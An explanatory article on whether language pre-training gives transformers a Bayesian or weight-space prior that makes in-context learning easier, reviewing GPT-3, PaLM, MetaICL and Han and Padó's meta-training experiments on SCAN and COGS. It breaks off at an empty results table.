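# Does language pre-training give models a prior that makes in-context learning easier than training small models from scratch?

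## What would it mean for pre-training to make in-context learning easier

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most are transformers, which take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". The output depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also depends on everything earlier in the sequence, because the computation at each position can use all the positions before it. Examples near the start of a prompt can therefore change the answer at the end.

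Pre-training means next-token prediction on a large general corpus. The network assigns probabilities to the next word of a web page, and a small change to the weights makes the actual word more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on one job, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, using several thousand labelled examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. A user writes a few demonstrations into the prompt, such as "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", and the model continues with "dog". Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as its prompt could hold. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pre-training.

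A network can also acquire the ability without any text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues meta-trained a randomly initialised transformer with 22.4 million parameters. For each training sequence, they drew a new linear function, wrote out inputs and outputs, and trained the network to predict each output from the pairs before it. Because the functions kept changing, the network could lower its loss only by finding a general way to infer a function from examples. After 500,000 steps of 64 sequences each, it fitted new linear functions about as well as least squares, the optimal method for that problem.

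In-context learning can come from language pre-training or from meta-training, and a researcher can combine the two by meta-training a pre-trained network. The question is whether and how the language pre-training then helps.

### Two senses of "prior"

The usual answer is that pre-training gives the model a favourable prior. Researchers use that word for two different things.

In Bayesian statistics a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, chosen before any data arrive. Here the hypotheses are tasks. Let p(t) be the prior probability of task t, D the demonstrations in the prompt, x the new input and y a possible answer. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, start from the standard formula for the ideal prediction, the posterior predictive. For a list of separate tasks it reads:

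p(y | x, D) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) p(t | D)

The last factor, p(t | D), is the probability of task t given the demonstrations D. It is proportional to the prior p(t) multiplied by the probability of the demonstrations under that task. The formula weights the answer each task would give by p(t | D).

Suppose the prompt contains the single demonstration "2 → 4" and the new input is 3. Doubling, squaring and adding two all fit the demonstration, but they give 6, 9 and 5 for the new input. If the prior gives the three rules probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the answers have those same probabilities. A second demonstration, "3 → 6", leaves only doubling, so the prior no longer makes a difference. The prior matters most when demonstrations are few or ambiguous.

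A network can learn to approximate this formula without having it programmed in. Müller and colleagues repeatedly drew a task from a prior, generated a small dataset from it, hid one label y, and trained a transformer to predict y from its input x and the remaining data D. The penalty was −log q(y | x, D), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct label. For any given x and D, the average penalty is lowest when q equals the true posterior predictive, so training pushes the network towards Bayesian prediction under that prior. On Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions for which exact predictions can be computed, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

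In meta-training from scratch, the prior is known because the experimenter wrote the procedure that generates the tasks. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed the same reading for models pre-trained on text, but no one has a list of the tasks implicit in a web corpus or of their probabilities. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) names this lack of knowledge and control as a major obstacle. Researchers cannot inspect the prior of a model like GPT-2 to see whether it is better, so they have to infer this from how the model performs.

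"Prior" can also refer to the weights a network starts with. Training changes the weights step by step, and some solutions are closer to a given starting point than others. Two networks with the same architecture can represent the same functions, but training them from different starting points can leave them with very different weights after a thousand steps. In this sense, a "better prior" is a starting point from which training reaches good solutions sooner.

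The two senses can coincide. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) shows this for linear regression fitted by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. Stopping after a fixed number of steps gives exactly the estimate that a Bayesian would reach with a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights. Taking fewer steps corresponds to a stronger prior, which keeps the estimate closer to those weights. In a nonlinear network the equivalence is only approximate. Stopping early still favours solutions near the starting weights, but the implied prior may not be the one the researcher intended.

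Researchers disagree about how much this looseness matters. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, sampled many small artificial languages from a Bayesian model and searched for starting weights from which a network could learn any such language quickly. These networks learned by updating their weights, not in context. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach a given level of performance, while the network with the tuned starting weights came close to the Bayesian learner's efficiency. McCoy and Griffiths described this as giving the network a prior and distinguished it from pre-training, which in their view mainly provides a head start on the later task and affects the network's biases only as a by-product. They also tried pre-training for their purpose,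 but it did not work well.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) replied that a favourable start is not a prior, since it leaves the training objective unchanged. To support this, Well and colleagues trained for 55 passes through the data, where McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15. The loss on the training strings kept falling while the loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where the test strings seldom repeated the training ones. A true Bayesian learner normally resists such overfitting however long it runs.

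Whether a good starting point counts as a "prior" seems to be partly a matter of definition. But an advantage that comes only from the starting point depends on how long training continues, and it can disappear.

Müller and colleagues' argument implies that meta-training gives a network the prior of the meta-training tasks, whatever its initial weights, if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training reaches the optimum. A pre-trained network and a randomly initialized one should then behave alike on tasks from that distribution after meta-training. If a gap remains, training may have stopped early or got stuck, there may have been too few distinct tasks, or the test may use tasks that meta-training never covered, for which its objective does not determine the answer.

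### How much a prior is worth in demonstrations

A small calculation shows the size of the effect for the Bayesian kind of prior. Suppose that one of many candidate rules is true and that each demonstration rules out half of the wrong ones, measured by their probability. The true rule starts with probability π. After n demonstrations its probability is

π / (π + (1 − π) / 2ⁿ)

and this reaches 90% once 2ⁿ is at least 9(1 − π)/π.

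If the learner begins with 1,024 equally likely rules, π is 1/1024. Thirteen demonstrations raise the probability of the true rule to 88.9%, and the fourteenth raises it past the threshold, to 94.1%. A learner whose prior favours rules of the right kind, and so gives the true rule a starting probability of 1/16, needs only 8 demonstrations. A learner whose prior favours other rules, and gives the true one a probability of 1/2²⁰ (about one in a million), needs 24. Each halving of the starting probability adds roughly one demonstration, but a rule that starts at exactly zero stays at zero however many demonstrations follow.

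A prior can therefore help or hurt, depending on the task. The learner with the well-matched prior needs six fewer demonstrations than the neutral learner, and the one with the badly matched prior needs ten more. Pre-training on text plausibly helps with translation, but it could hurt on a task that reverses the ordinary meaning of words.

Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved a general result of the same form. They bounded the expected distance between the true task and the tasks that an ideal Bayesian predictor infers. The leading term is proportional to log(1/π) divided by the number of examples in the prompt, where π is now the prior density at the true task. Rarer tasks therefore take more examples to infer, but the number grows only logarithmically with 1/π.

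They also trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from different distributions. Some distributions concentrated on typical tasks, while others had heavier tails, giving more probability to unusual ones. Transformers trained on concentrated distributions did best on test tasks close to the typical ones, while those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did better on tasks far from them. The heavy-tailed advantage faded when there were few distinct training tasks. These results suggest that no single prior, even a broad one, is best for every test.

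### Three meanings of "easier"

The claim that pre-training makes in-context learning easier could refer to any of three quantities.

- **Fewer demonstrations at test time.** The finished model reaches a given accuracy from a shorter prompt. The calculation above concerns this quantity. Researchers measure it by plotting error against the number of demonstrations, as Garg and colleagues did: on linear functions with 20 unknown coefficients, their transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40.
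- **Fewer meta-training steps or less meta-training data.** The network acquires the ability to learn in context sooner. Garg and colleagues spent 32 million training sequences on their random network, and a pre-trained one might get by with far fewer. This is where a good starting point in weight space should pay off most directly.
- **Higher final accuracy.** The pre-trained network ends up better even when both have had as much meta-training as they can use.

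One of these can hold without the others. The clearest illustration comes from learning by weight updates. McCoy and Griffiths trained networks with tuned and ordinary starting points on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On the full corpus, the tuned network reached 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, a statistically significant difference but a negligible one in practice. With half the data, the figures were 22.7 and 23.4. For a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the data, they were 51.2 and 57.4. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the starting point hardly matters or that it matters a good deal, depending on whether they looked only at the full corpus or only at the smallest sample.

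A single accuracy figure at the end of meta-training has the same weakness, because readers can't use it to distinguish a model that only learned faster from one that would have stayed ahead indefinitely. To separate these cases, a study has to report results at several points in meta-training and for several prompt lengths.

### The two-by-two design

Even a large and lasting lead over a randomly initialized network after meta-training would not prove that pre-training makes in-context learning easier. A pre-trained model has already learned a lot about words, grammar and common notation, which helps with most language tasks whether or not the prompt contains demonstrations. That knowledge alone may explain the lead.

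The natural remedy is to vary both the model's starting weights (pre-trained or random) and the training that follows. That training is either meta-training on sequences of demonstrations or ordinary supervised training on the same examples one at a time, with no demonstrations in the prompt. Han and Padó (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, compared GPT-2 and a small untrained transformer along these lines and concluded that pre-training gives a prior "more conducive to in-context learning".

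The useful measure is how much more meta-training improves a pre-trained model than a randomly initialized one, which is the interaction between pre-training and meta-training. The example below uses invented accuracies to show the calculation.

| Starting point | Ordinary training | Meta-training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Pre-trained, general lead only | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
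| Pre-trained, with an added prior for in-context learning | 50% | 90% | 40 points |

In the second row, pre-training adds 20 points under either kind of training, so the interaction is zero and a general lead explains the whole difference. In the third row, the lead grows from 20 points to 30 when the model has demonstrations. A prior specific to in-context learning should produce this 10-point increase, because it cannot help when the prompt is empty.

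For the comparison to be valid, the pre-trained and randomly initialized networks must differ only in their starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths met this condition in their own setting by using the same architecture and learning procedure for both networks. If the pre-trained network is also larger, or splits text into tokens differently, the interaction may be due to those differences instead.

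A real advantage can appear as a zero or negative interaction. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that starts high has less room to gain. The interaction can also shrink if the baseline models receive demonstrations at test time. A pre-trained model may already use them well, which raises its baseline and reduces its gain from meta-training, even though pre-training did help it learn in context. The interaction is also noisier than a direct comparison because it is a difference between two differences. If the four averages are independent and equally uncertain, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a comparison between two of them, so a study needs twice as many training runs to measure it equally well.

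## Why do most researchers credit pre-training with in-context ability?

Han and Padó wrote that their conclusion in favour of pre-training "agrees with the general consensus in the research community". They cited the GPT-3 paper, Chowdhery and colleagues' 2022 paper on Google's PaLM, and a paper on MetaICL, a method for meta-training language models. The results behind this consensus are strong, but most of them come from comparing one pre-trained model with another, so they don't show how a network trained from scratch would have done.

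### GPT-3 and the two loops

Brown and colleagues described pre-training as a form of meta-learning with two nested loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights over a huge body of text. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed and the model picks up patterns within a single sequence. Documents sometimes repeat a small task, as in a page of sums or a list of words with their translations, and a model that infers the pattern from the first few lines predicts the later lines better. Training on next-token prediction can therefore produce in-context learning even though nobody set it as a goal.

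In this picture, pre-training is itself the meta-training, not preparation for it. GPT-3 began this training from random weights, as did the small transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions. The two networks differ in size and in the sequences they trained on.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and tested them by prompting alone. One task was to remove stray characters from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". The largest model, GPT-3, got 8% of these right from an instruction alone, 45% with one demonstration and 67% with 100. Brown and colleagues took this as evidence that the model learned the task from the prompt, since it rarely succeeded without demonstrations and such strings are unlikely to occur in web text. By contrast, they thought the model must have learned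 translation in pre-training. Demonstrations didn't help on some tasks. GPT-3 reversed the letters of a word correctly less than 1% of the time, even with 100 demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues found that adding demonstrations improved accuracy more in larger models. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy without demonstrations rose steadily with model size, and accuracy with many demonstrations rose faster. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86% but lowered the smallest model's from about 43% to 22%.

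A better prior is only one possible explanation for the steeper curves. In the idealised calculation from the previous section, a better prior moves the learning curve to the left without changing its shape. A small model with a flat curve may be on the slow early part of that same curve, in which case a longer prompt would help it. It may instead extract less information from each demonstration, or it may identify the task correctly but be unable to carry it out.

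There is some evidence that larger models make better use of demonstrations. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports tests on several model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM, using demonstrations whose labels were swapped, so that positive examples were labeled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, while large models could follow the swapped ones. If larger models differed only in having stronger expectations from pre-training, these demonstrations should have influenced them less than they influenced small models.

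### PaLM

PaLM used the same approach at a larger scale. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of architectures, lists it as a next-token predictor with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens from web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, source code and social media. That is about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 2.6 times as many training tokens.

*WinoDict* (2022) tests whether PaLM and GPT-3 models can use a new word after reading its definition. It takes puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, replaces the word that determines the answer with an invented one, and defines that word in the prompt. Accuracy rose with model size and with the number of demonstrations (zero, one or five). The 8-billion-parameter PaLM and the three smallest GPT-3 models stayed close to chance. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM also fell to chance when the prompt left out the definition, so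 it must have been getting the meaning from the prompt. Yet the models consistently scored at least 18 points lower than on the original puzzles with familiar words. Part of that gap is presumably due to knowledge of the familiar words stored in the weights, which helps a pre-trained model whether or not it can learn in context.

Size is not the full explanation either. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of language-model tests, on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored close to chance. The PaLM model also used less training compute. Better data, a different architecture or an improved training procedure could each account for the difference. Of the large-model results, this one comes closest to varying the pre-training itself, but the models differed in several ways at once and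 both were extensively pre-trained.

### Meta-training a model that already knows English

The third work Han and Padó cited, *MetaICL* (2021), has a separate meta-training stage. Min, Lewis and colleagues started from the pre-trained GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million parameters. At each step they drew a task, sampled 17 examples of it, and trained the model to predict the last answer from the 16 examples before it. Their 142 datasets covered classification, question answering, paraphrase and inference between sentences, and they always tested on tasks left out of meta-training.

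In their main setting, Min and colleagues meta-trained GPT-2 Large on 61 tasks with plenty of data and tested it on 26 tasks with little. Given 16 demonstrations, the original model averaged 38.2 out of 100 and the meta-trained version averaged 43.3. A third version, trained on the same 61 tasks but without demonstrations in training or at test time, averaged 35.6, so exposure to more tasks does not explain the gain. In a variant that scores each label by how well it predicts the input, instead of the reverse, meta-training raised the average from 43.1 to 49.1. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored about the same (48.6) with this scoring method and no meta-training.

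Two further experiments by Min and colleagues complicate the use of MetaICL as evidence for a prior from pre-training. They repeated the meta-training with only 13 tasks. The score was 45.6 when the tasks were varied, but 38.8 when all 13 concerned sentiment, topic or hate speech, which was hardly better than with no meta-training. Pre-training alone did not ensure that practice on a few kinds of task would carry over to others.

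The other experiment replaced label words with random English ones, so that "entailment" might become "apple". On the classification tasks, where random guessing scores 36.0, the best result from the original GPT-2 Large fell from 46.3 to 37.7. Models meta-trained with the usual labels did no better. But when Min and colleagues drew new random words at every step of meta-training, the score on replaced labels reached 43.5. A pre-trained model of this size could apparently learn little from demonstrations unless the label words indicated the task. Most of its ability to learn an arbitrary labelling came from meta-training.

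Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021) developed nearly the same method at the same time in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, adding a written instruction to each prompt. They used 204 yes-or-no classification tasks and kept about 70 for testing. They measured AUC-ROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. With five demonstrations, in-context tuning beat prompting the raw GPT-2 models by about 10 points. Much of that improvement did not depend on demonstrations. GPT-2 Large scored 58.3% without further training, 66.3% after training on instructions alone, and 69.8% after in-context tuning.

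Chen and colleagues also compared in-context tuning, their method, with MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which searches for starting weights that a few gradient steps on a new task's examples can turn into a good model. In-context tuning scored about 6 points higher on GPT-2 Large and about 4 points higher on GPT-2 Medium. They argued that it makes better use of the inductive bias of pre-trained models, meaning the models' existing tendency to match patterns in the prompt.

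This is a reasonable conjecture, but the comparison cannot confirm it, because both methods started from the same pre-trained weights. The MAML results also look weak. On GPT-2 Large, MAML scored 63.9 with five examples, below the 66.3 of the instruction-trained model that saw none. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-trained model on the five examples, it reached 69.4, almost level with in-context tuning. Sinha, Yue and colleagues (2024) objected in *MAML-en-LLM* that the MAML baseline used a simplified gradient and only one task in each inner step. Their fuller version of MAML, used to train GPT-2 Medium for in-context learning, beat MetaICL by an average of about 2% on unfamiliar subject areas. The six-point gap is therefore better evidence about one implementation of MAML than about what pre-training provides.

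### Few-shot prompts as training data today

The 2021 studies aimed for one model that could handle any new task from its prompt. Later work also uses few-shot prompts to adapt a model to a single task. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2 models on prompts made from a small set of labelled examples, then supplied examples from the same set at test time. They compared this with prompting alone and with ordinary fine-tuning on one example at a time.

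With 30 labelled examples for each of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 72.3% with the combined method, 64.6% with prompting alone and 62.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. The corresponding figures for the 2-billion-parameter model were 55.3%, 37.2% and 27.3%. The combined method therefore beat ordinary fine-tuning by 28 points for the small model and about 10 for the large one, although the large model was already much better at learning from prompts. As noted in the previous section, a smaller gain need not mean less in-context ability.

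Bornschein and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helped greatly on some tasks and hurt slightly on others. In one task, the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must output "even" or "odd" for each digit. Prompting the 27-billion-parameter model with 300 examples gave an accuracy of about 2% at best. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and the combined method needed only about 30. For translation from low-resource languages into English, both kinds of fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting alone. They suggested that the model was relying on translation skills from pre-training, and that further weight updates weakened those skills.

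Some researchers now expect better pre-training to make demonstrations less valuable. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that proprietary models gained less from demonstrations than open-source ones, and cites this as confirmation that models with stronger priors need them less. Brown and colleagues had found that larger models gained more from demonstrations, and took this as a sign that they were better meta-learners. Both interpretations can be right, because a model that already performs a task well from the instruction has little left to gain, whereas one that barely understands the task can gain a lot if it can use the demonstrations. But if researchers can credit pre-training for both large and small gains, the size of the gain alone cannot show whether pre-training supplied a useful prior.

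### The missing comparison

MetaICL, in-context tuning and the Gemma-2 experiments can each fill one row of the two-by-two design from the previous section. Their scores use different measures, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Method and pre-trained model | Trained and tested without demonstrations | Trained and tested with demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaICL, GPT-2 Large | 35.6 | 43.3 | 7.7 |
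| In-context tuning, GPT-2 Large | 66.3 | 69.8 | 3.5 |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, Gemma-2 27B, 30 examples | 62.6 | 72.3 | 9.7 |

The main results of these papers also lack a comparison with the same network trained from random weights, so nobody can calculate how much of each gain depends on pre-training.

The omission is understandable, since the researchers wanted better language models and had no practical reason to discard the pre-training. Besides, a randomly initialised network would almost certainly have failed. Min and colleagues' meta-training used at most 250 million tokens (30,000 steps of eight sequences, each up to 1,024 tokens long), less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training data, and only the final answer in each sequence counted towards the loss. The network would have had to learn English from that signal. Its failure would have been poor evidence about in-context learning,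 because a network must be able to read the demonstrations to learn from them.

The consensus therefore holds in a limited form. GPT-3 shows that language pre-training can produce in-context learning without further training, and MetaICL and in-context tuning show that meta-training can improve on what pre-training provides. These experiments did not test the stronger claim that a pre-trained network will beat one trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, or reach the same level sooner. They also don't show that pre-training is necessary, since Garg and colleagues' transformer learned in context without it.

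Elsewhere in their paper, Han and Padó described MetaICL and in-context tuning more narrowly, as evidence that meta-trained language models outperform the same models before meta-training. They trained models from scratch in their main experiments to keep pre-training from confounding the results. They added GPT-2 in a final experiment, on tasks with vocabularies of 30 and 871 words, which are small enough for a new network to learn without pre-training.

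## What happened when GPT-2 and a small untrained transformer were meta-trained alike?

Han and Padó were mainly interested in compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who learns the invented verb "dax" from the phrase "dax twice" can also understand "dax thrice" if they know "thrice" from phrases like "eat thrice". Neural networks often fail at this. Han and Padó suspected that this is partly because ordinary training presents each example on its own. When a network computes its answer to "dax thrice", "eat thrice" isn't in its input, so training does little to make it represent "thrice" as a reusable part. If the prompt contained earlier examples, and the network needed them to answer correctly, it might learn to recombine parts. Experiments 1 to 4 test this idea, and Experiment 5 adds GPT-2.

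### New combinations of known parts

The first task, SCAN, comes from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). The network translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times, because the imaginary agent jumps after each quarter turn. A small grammar with 13 words generates 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct action sequence. A learner that has seen "jump" only on its own, but knows "after", "twice" and "around left" from commands with other verbs, has enough information to translate "jump around left after jump twice".

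How hard SCAN is depends on how its commands are split between training and test. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one word at a time. When they split the commands at random, with 80% for training, their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When they trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on commands that needed more, the best network got 20.8% right.

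Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, looked for a less arbitrary way to make such a division. They called the basic rules behind the examples atoms, and the combinations of rules compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test question "Who produced Inception?" then uses the same atoms in a new compound. To measure how far a training set and a test set differ, they used the formula

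D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with nothing in common give 1. They set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. With the lower value, making a compound a hundred times rarer in training shrinks its term by only 37%, whereas removing it altogether reduces the term to zero. The compound score therefore depends mostly on whether a combination occurs in training at all, and much less on how often.

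A search procedure then assigns examples to the two sets so that the compounds differ as much as possible while the atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues ran it three times on SCAN, with different random choices, to produce the "maximum compound divergence" splits MCD1, MCD2 and MCD3. Their compound divergence is about 0.73 or 0.74, compared with 0.05 for a random split. A standard transformer scored 100% on the random split and averaged 1.1% on the three MCD splits.

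Han and Padó used the same splits, each with 8,365 training and 1,045 test examples, and described MCD1 as the easiest. A likely reason is that about 36% of the command patterns in the MCD1 test set also occur in its training set, compared with about 1% for the other two splits. A pattern is a command with blanks in place of its verb and interchangeable words, such as "left" and "right".

The second task was COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020), in which the network translates an English sentence into a logical form that lists who did what to whom. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) gives the example "A hedgehog ate the cake." Leaving out an entry for the cake, its logical form is `hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so the hedgehog (1) eats the cake (4). In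 the training set, "hedgehog" always appears as a subject, but the test set has sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is an object.

Other COGS test sentences move a whole phrase to a new position. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, but the test includes sentences where they are subjects, such as "The pizza in the oven burned." Small transformers trained on COGS alone usually do well when a familiar word appears in a new role but poorly when a familiar phrase structure does. Moisio and colleagues argue that transformers can overcome this weakness. They found that adding more kinds of noun phrase to the training data improved results on the structural test too. COGS has 24,155 training examples and 21,000 test examples.

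Han and Padó rewrote the outputs of both tasks in a shorter notation to fit more examples into one sequence. In SCAN, four repetitions of RTURN JUMP became (RTURN JUMP) * 4. In COGS, they dropped the brackets and wrote each variable as a bare number, which cut the average output from 51 tokens to 28. Software can convert both short notations back to the originals without loss, but the change seems to have made SCAN easier. A standard encoder-decoder transformer scored 41.7% on MCD1, 20.3% on MCD2 and 17.1% on MCD3 with the short notation, while published scores on the original notation were all below 2%. Their SCAN results should therefore be compared only with others in the same notation.

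### Turning one dataset into many few-shot problems

Han and Padó built each training sequence by joining M input-output pairs drawn from the training set in random order. One special token separated each input from its output, and another separated the pairs. With M = 3, a sequence might be "run twice, RUN * 2; jump, JUMP; jump twice, JUMP * 2". Each prediction depends only on what comes before it, so one sequence contains M − 1 few-shot problems. The second output has one demonstration before it, the third has two, and so on.

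The network learned to predict outputs only, and the first output in each sequence did not count because no demonstration comes before it. For a sequence of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log q(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where q is the probability the network gives to the correct token and the sum runs over the output tokens from the second pair onwards. Training lowers the average of L over random sequences. There are about 10⁹⁸ ways to draw an ordered sequence of 25 pairs from the 8,365 in a SCAN training set, so the network almost never sees the same sequence twice.

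During meta-training, the network sees the same pairs repeatedly, so it could store the answers in its weights and ignore the demonstrations. Han and Padó countered this on SCAN with label shuffling. For example, they might swap the symbols JUMP and RUN throughout a sequence, so that "jump" maps to RUN and "run twice" to JUMP * 2. The assignment changes between sequences, so the network can only learn what "jump" stands for from the other pairs in the same sequence. The random label words in MetaICL had a similar purpose. Label shuffling needs a small vocabulary, because the demonstrations have to reveal what each symbol means. The COGS vocabulary is too large for that, so Han and Padó left COGS unshuffled.

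At test time the prompt contains k pairs from the training set followed by one test input, and k is M − 1 unless stated otherwise. Han and Padó chose these demonstrations at random, so a given prompt may contain nothing useful for the test input. Except in Experiment 4, they took no demonstrations from the test set, so the new combinations stayed unseen until the test input. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

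The network trained from scratch had eight layers and 25.2 million parameters, close to the size of the one Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions. The baseline for ordinary training was the same network with M = 1 and no demonstrations. It trained on SCAN for 10,000 steps with 256 examples each, or 2.56 million examples. The meta-trained network trained for up to 20,000 steps with five sequences each, or 2.5 million pairs at M = 25. At M = 25, therefore, any advantage for meta-training cannot be due to more examples.

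All SCAN results are averages over five training runs, and all COGS results are averages over three. Han and Padó did not systematically tune the training settings, and most of the values they used were first guesses.

### What the small transformer learned from meta-training

Experiment 1 compared ordinary training with meta-training. Without label shuffling, meta-training raised the small transformer's accuracy from 21.8% to 60.4% on MCD1, from 25.6% to 53.3% on MCD2, from 19.7% to 50.7% on MCD3, and from 51.9% to 75.7% on COGS. On GeoQuery, a dataset of questions to a geography database, accuracy rose only from 37.4% to 40.8%. Han and Padó attribute this small gain to the dataset's size, since a network can easily memorise its 262 distinct training examples.

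Label shuffling raised accuracy further on MCD1, to 71.2%, and on MCD2, to 74.8%, but lowered it on MCD3 from 50.7% to 38.7%. With or without shuffling, the meta-trained network beat every other approach in the comparison on all three SCAN splits. On COGS it scored slightly lower than an encoder-decoder transformer by Csordás and colleagues, which had reached 80% in 2021 with ordinary training.

These gains do not show that the network was learning from its demonstrations. The runs without shuffling differed from ordinary training only in how the examples were laid out. Han and Padó thought this layout might have acted as regularisation, discouraging the network from fitting the training examples too narrowly. They ran the next three experiments to find out more.

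Experiment 2 varied the number of pairs per training sequence, using 10, 25 and 50 for SCAN and 5, 10 and 25 for COGS. Longer sequences contain more few-shot problems, and they generally led to better results. On MCD3, accuracy kept rising up to 50 pairs. On MCD1 and MCD2, the networks trained with shuffling did best at 25 pairs and worse at 50. Han and Padó read this as a sign of overfitting, since each new answer requires less generalization when many demonstrations are available. Longer sequences also helped on COGS, but with diminishing gains.

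Experiment 3 varied the number of demonstrations in the prompt from 1 to 49 on SCAN, without further training the networks. This tests more directly whether a network uses its demonstrations, since one that doesn't should not improve when given more. Every SCAN network improved, including those trained without label shuffling. Among the networks trained with shuffling, those trained on the best sequence length still did better when all received the same number of demonstrations. So training on longer sequences made them better at using a prompt of a given length, as well as allowing longer prompts at test time.

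On COGS, only the network trained with M = 25 showed a clear improvement. Han and Padó concluded that the COGS networks appeared to have memorised the training examples, with the sequence format acting as regularisation. They explain that a few random COGS sentences seldom contain the words and structures needed for the next one, whereas SCAN has so few words that almost any handful of commands is informative. A higher COGS score after meta-training therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has become much better at in-context learning.

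In Experiment 4, Han and Padó set aside 49 test examples and used them as demonstrations in place of training examples, so the demonstrations contained kinds of combination that were absent from training. Every network trained with label shuffling became more accurate with some number of these demonstrations. Accuracy improved at most prompt lengths on MCD2 and at all plotted lengths on MCD3. The networks trained without shuffling showed no clear ability to learn from the new examples, especially on the harder splits. Han and Padó interpreted this as a conflict between memorisation and in-context learning, in which a network that can produce memorised answers learns less from an unfamiliar prompt. All the networks did much worse with 49 demonstrations because they failed to end their answers correctly. This probably happened because the answers came at positions far beyond those in training.

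Meta-training on SCAN may not produce a general-purpose learner. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) examined a related method, meta-learning for compositionality, in which each training sequence follows its own small grammar. The transformer answered 95.2% of the new questions in the standard benchmark. But its accuracy was zero on single-reference function rules, a simple form absent from meta-training, even though the prompt contained demonstrations. More demonstrations could also reduce accuracy. A transformer meta-trained with 15 demonstrations fell from 88% to 41% when the number in the prompt grew from 25 to 40. Willkomm and colleagues concluded that the networks recombined familiar structures and had not learned to infer rules in general. They did not test Han and Padó's networks, but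 those networks showed a similar drop with very long prompts.

### GPT-2 under the same training

For Experiment 5, Han and Padó replaced the randomly initialised network with a pre-trained one, the "gpt2" checkpoint on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card, this is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. That is about five times as many as the network trained from scratch had. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding Wikipedia.

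Han and Padó fine-tuned one group of GPT-2 models in the ordinary way, with M = 1, and meta-trained another with M = 10 or 25. They did not try M = 50, possibly because this GPT-2's context window holds at most 1,024 tokens. They halved the learning rate but otherwise kept the small transformer's training settings. They did not shuffle labels for GPT-2 on either task.

The table gives the average percentage of test outputs that were entirely correct, with the standard deviation across training runs. For the meta-trained models, the scores are for the best value of M on each dataset.

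| Model and training | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
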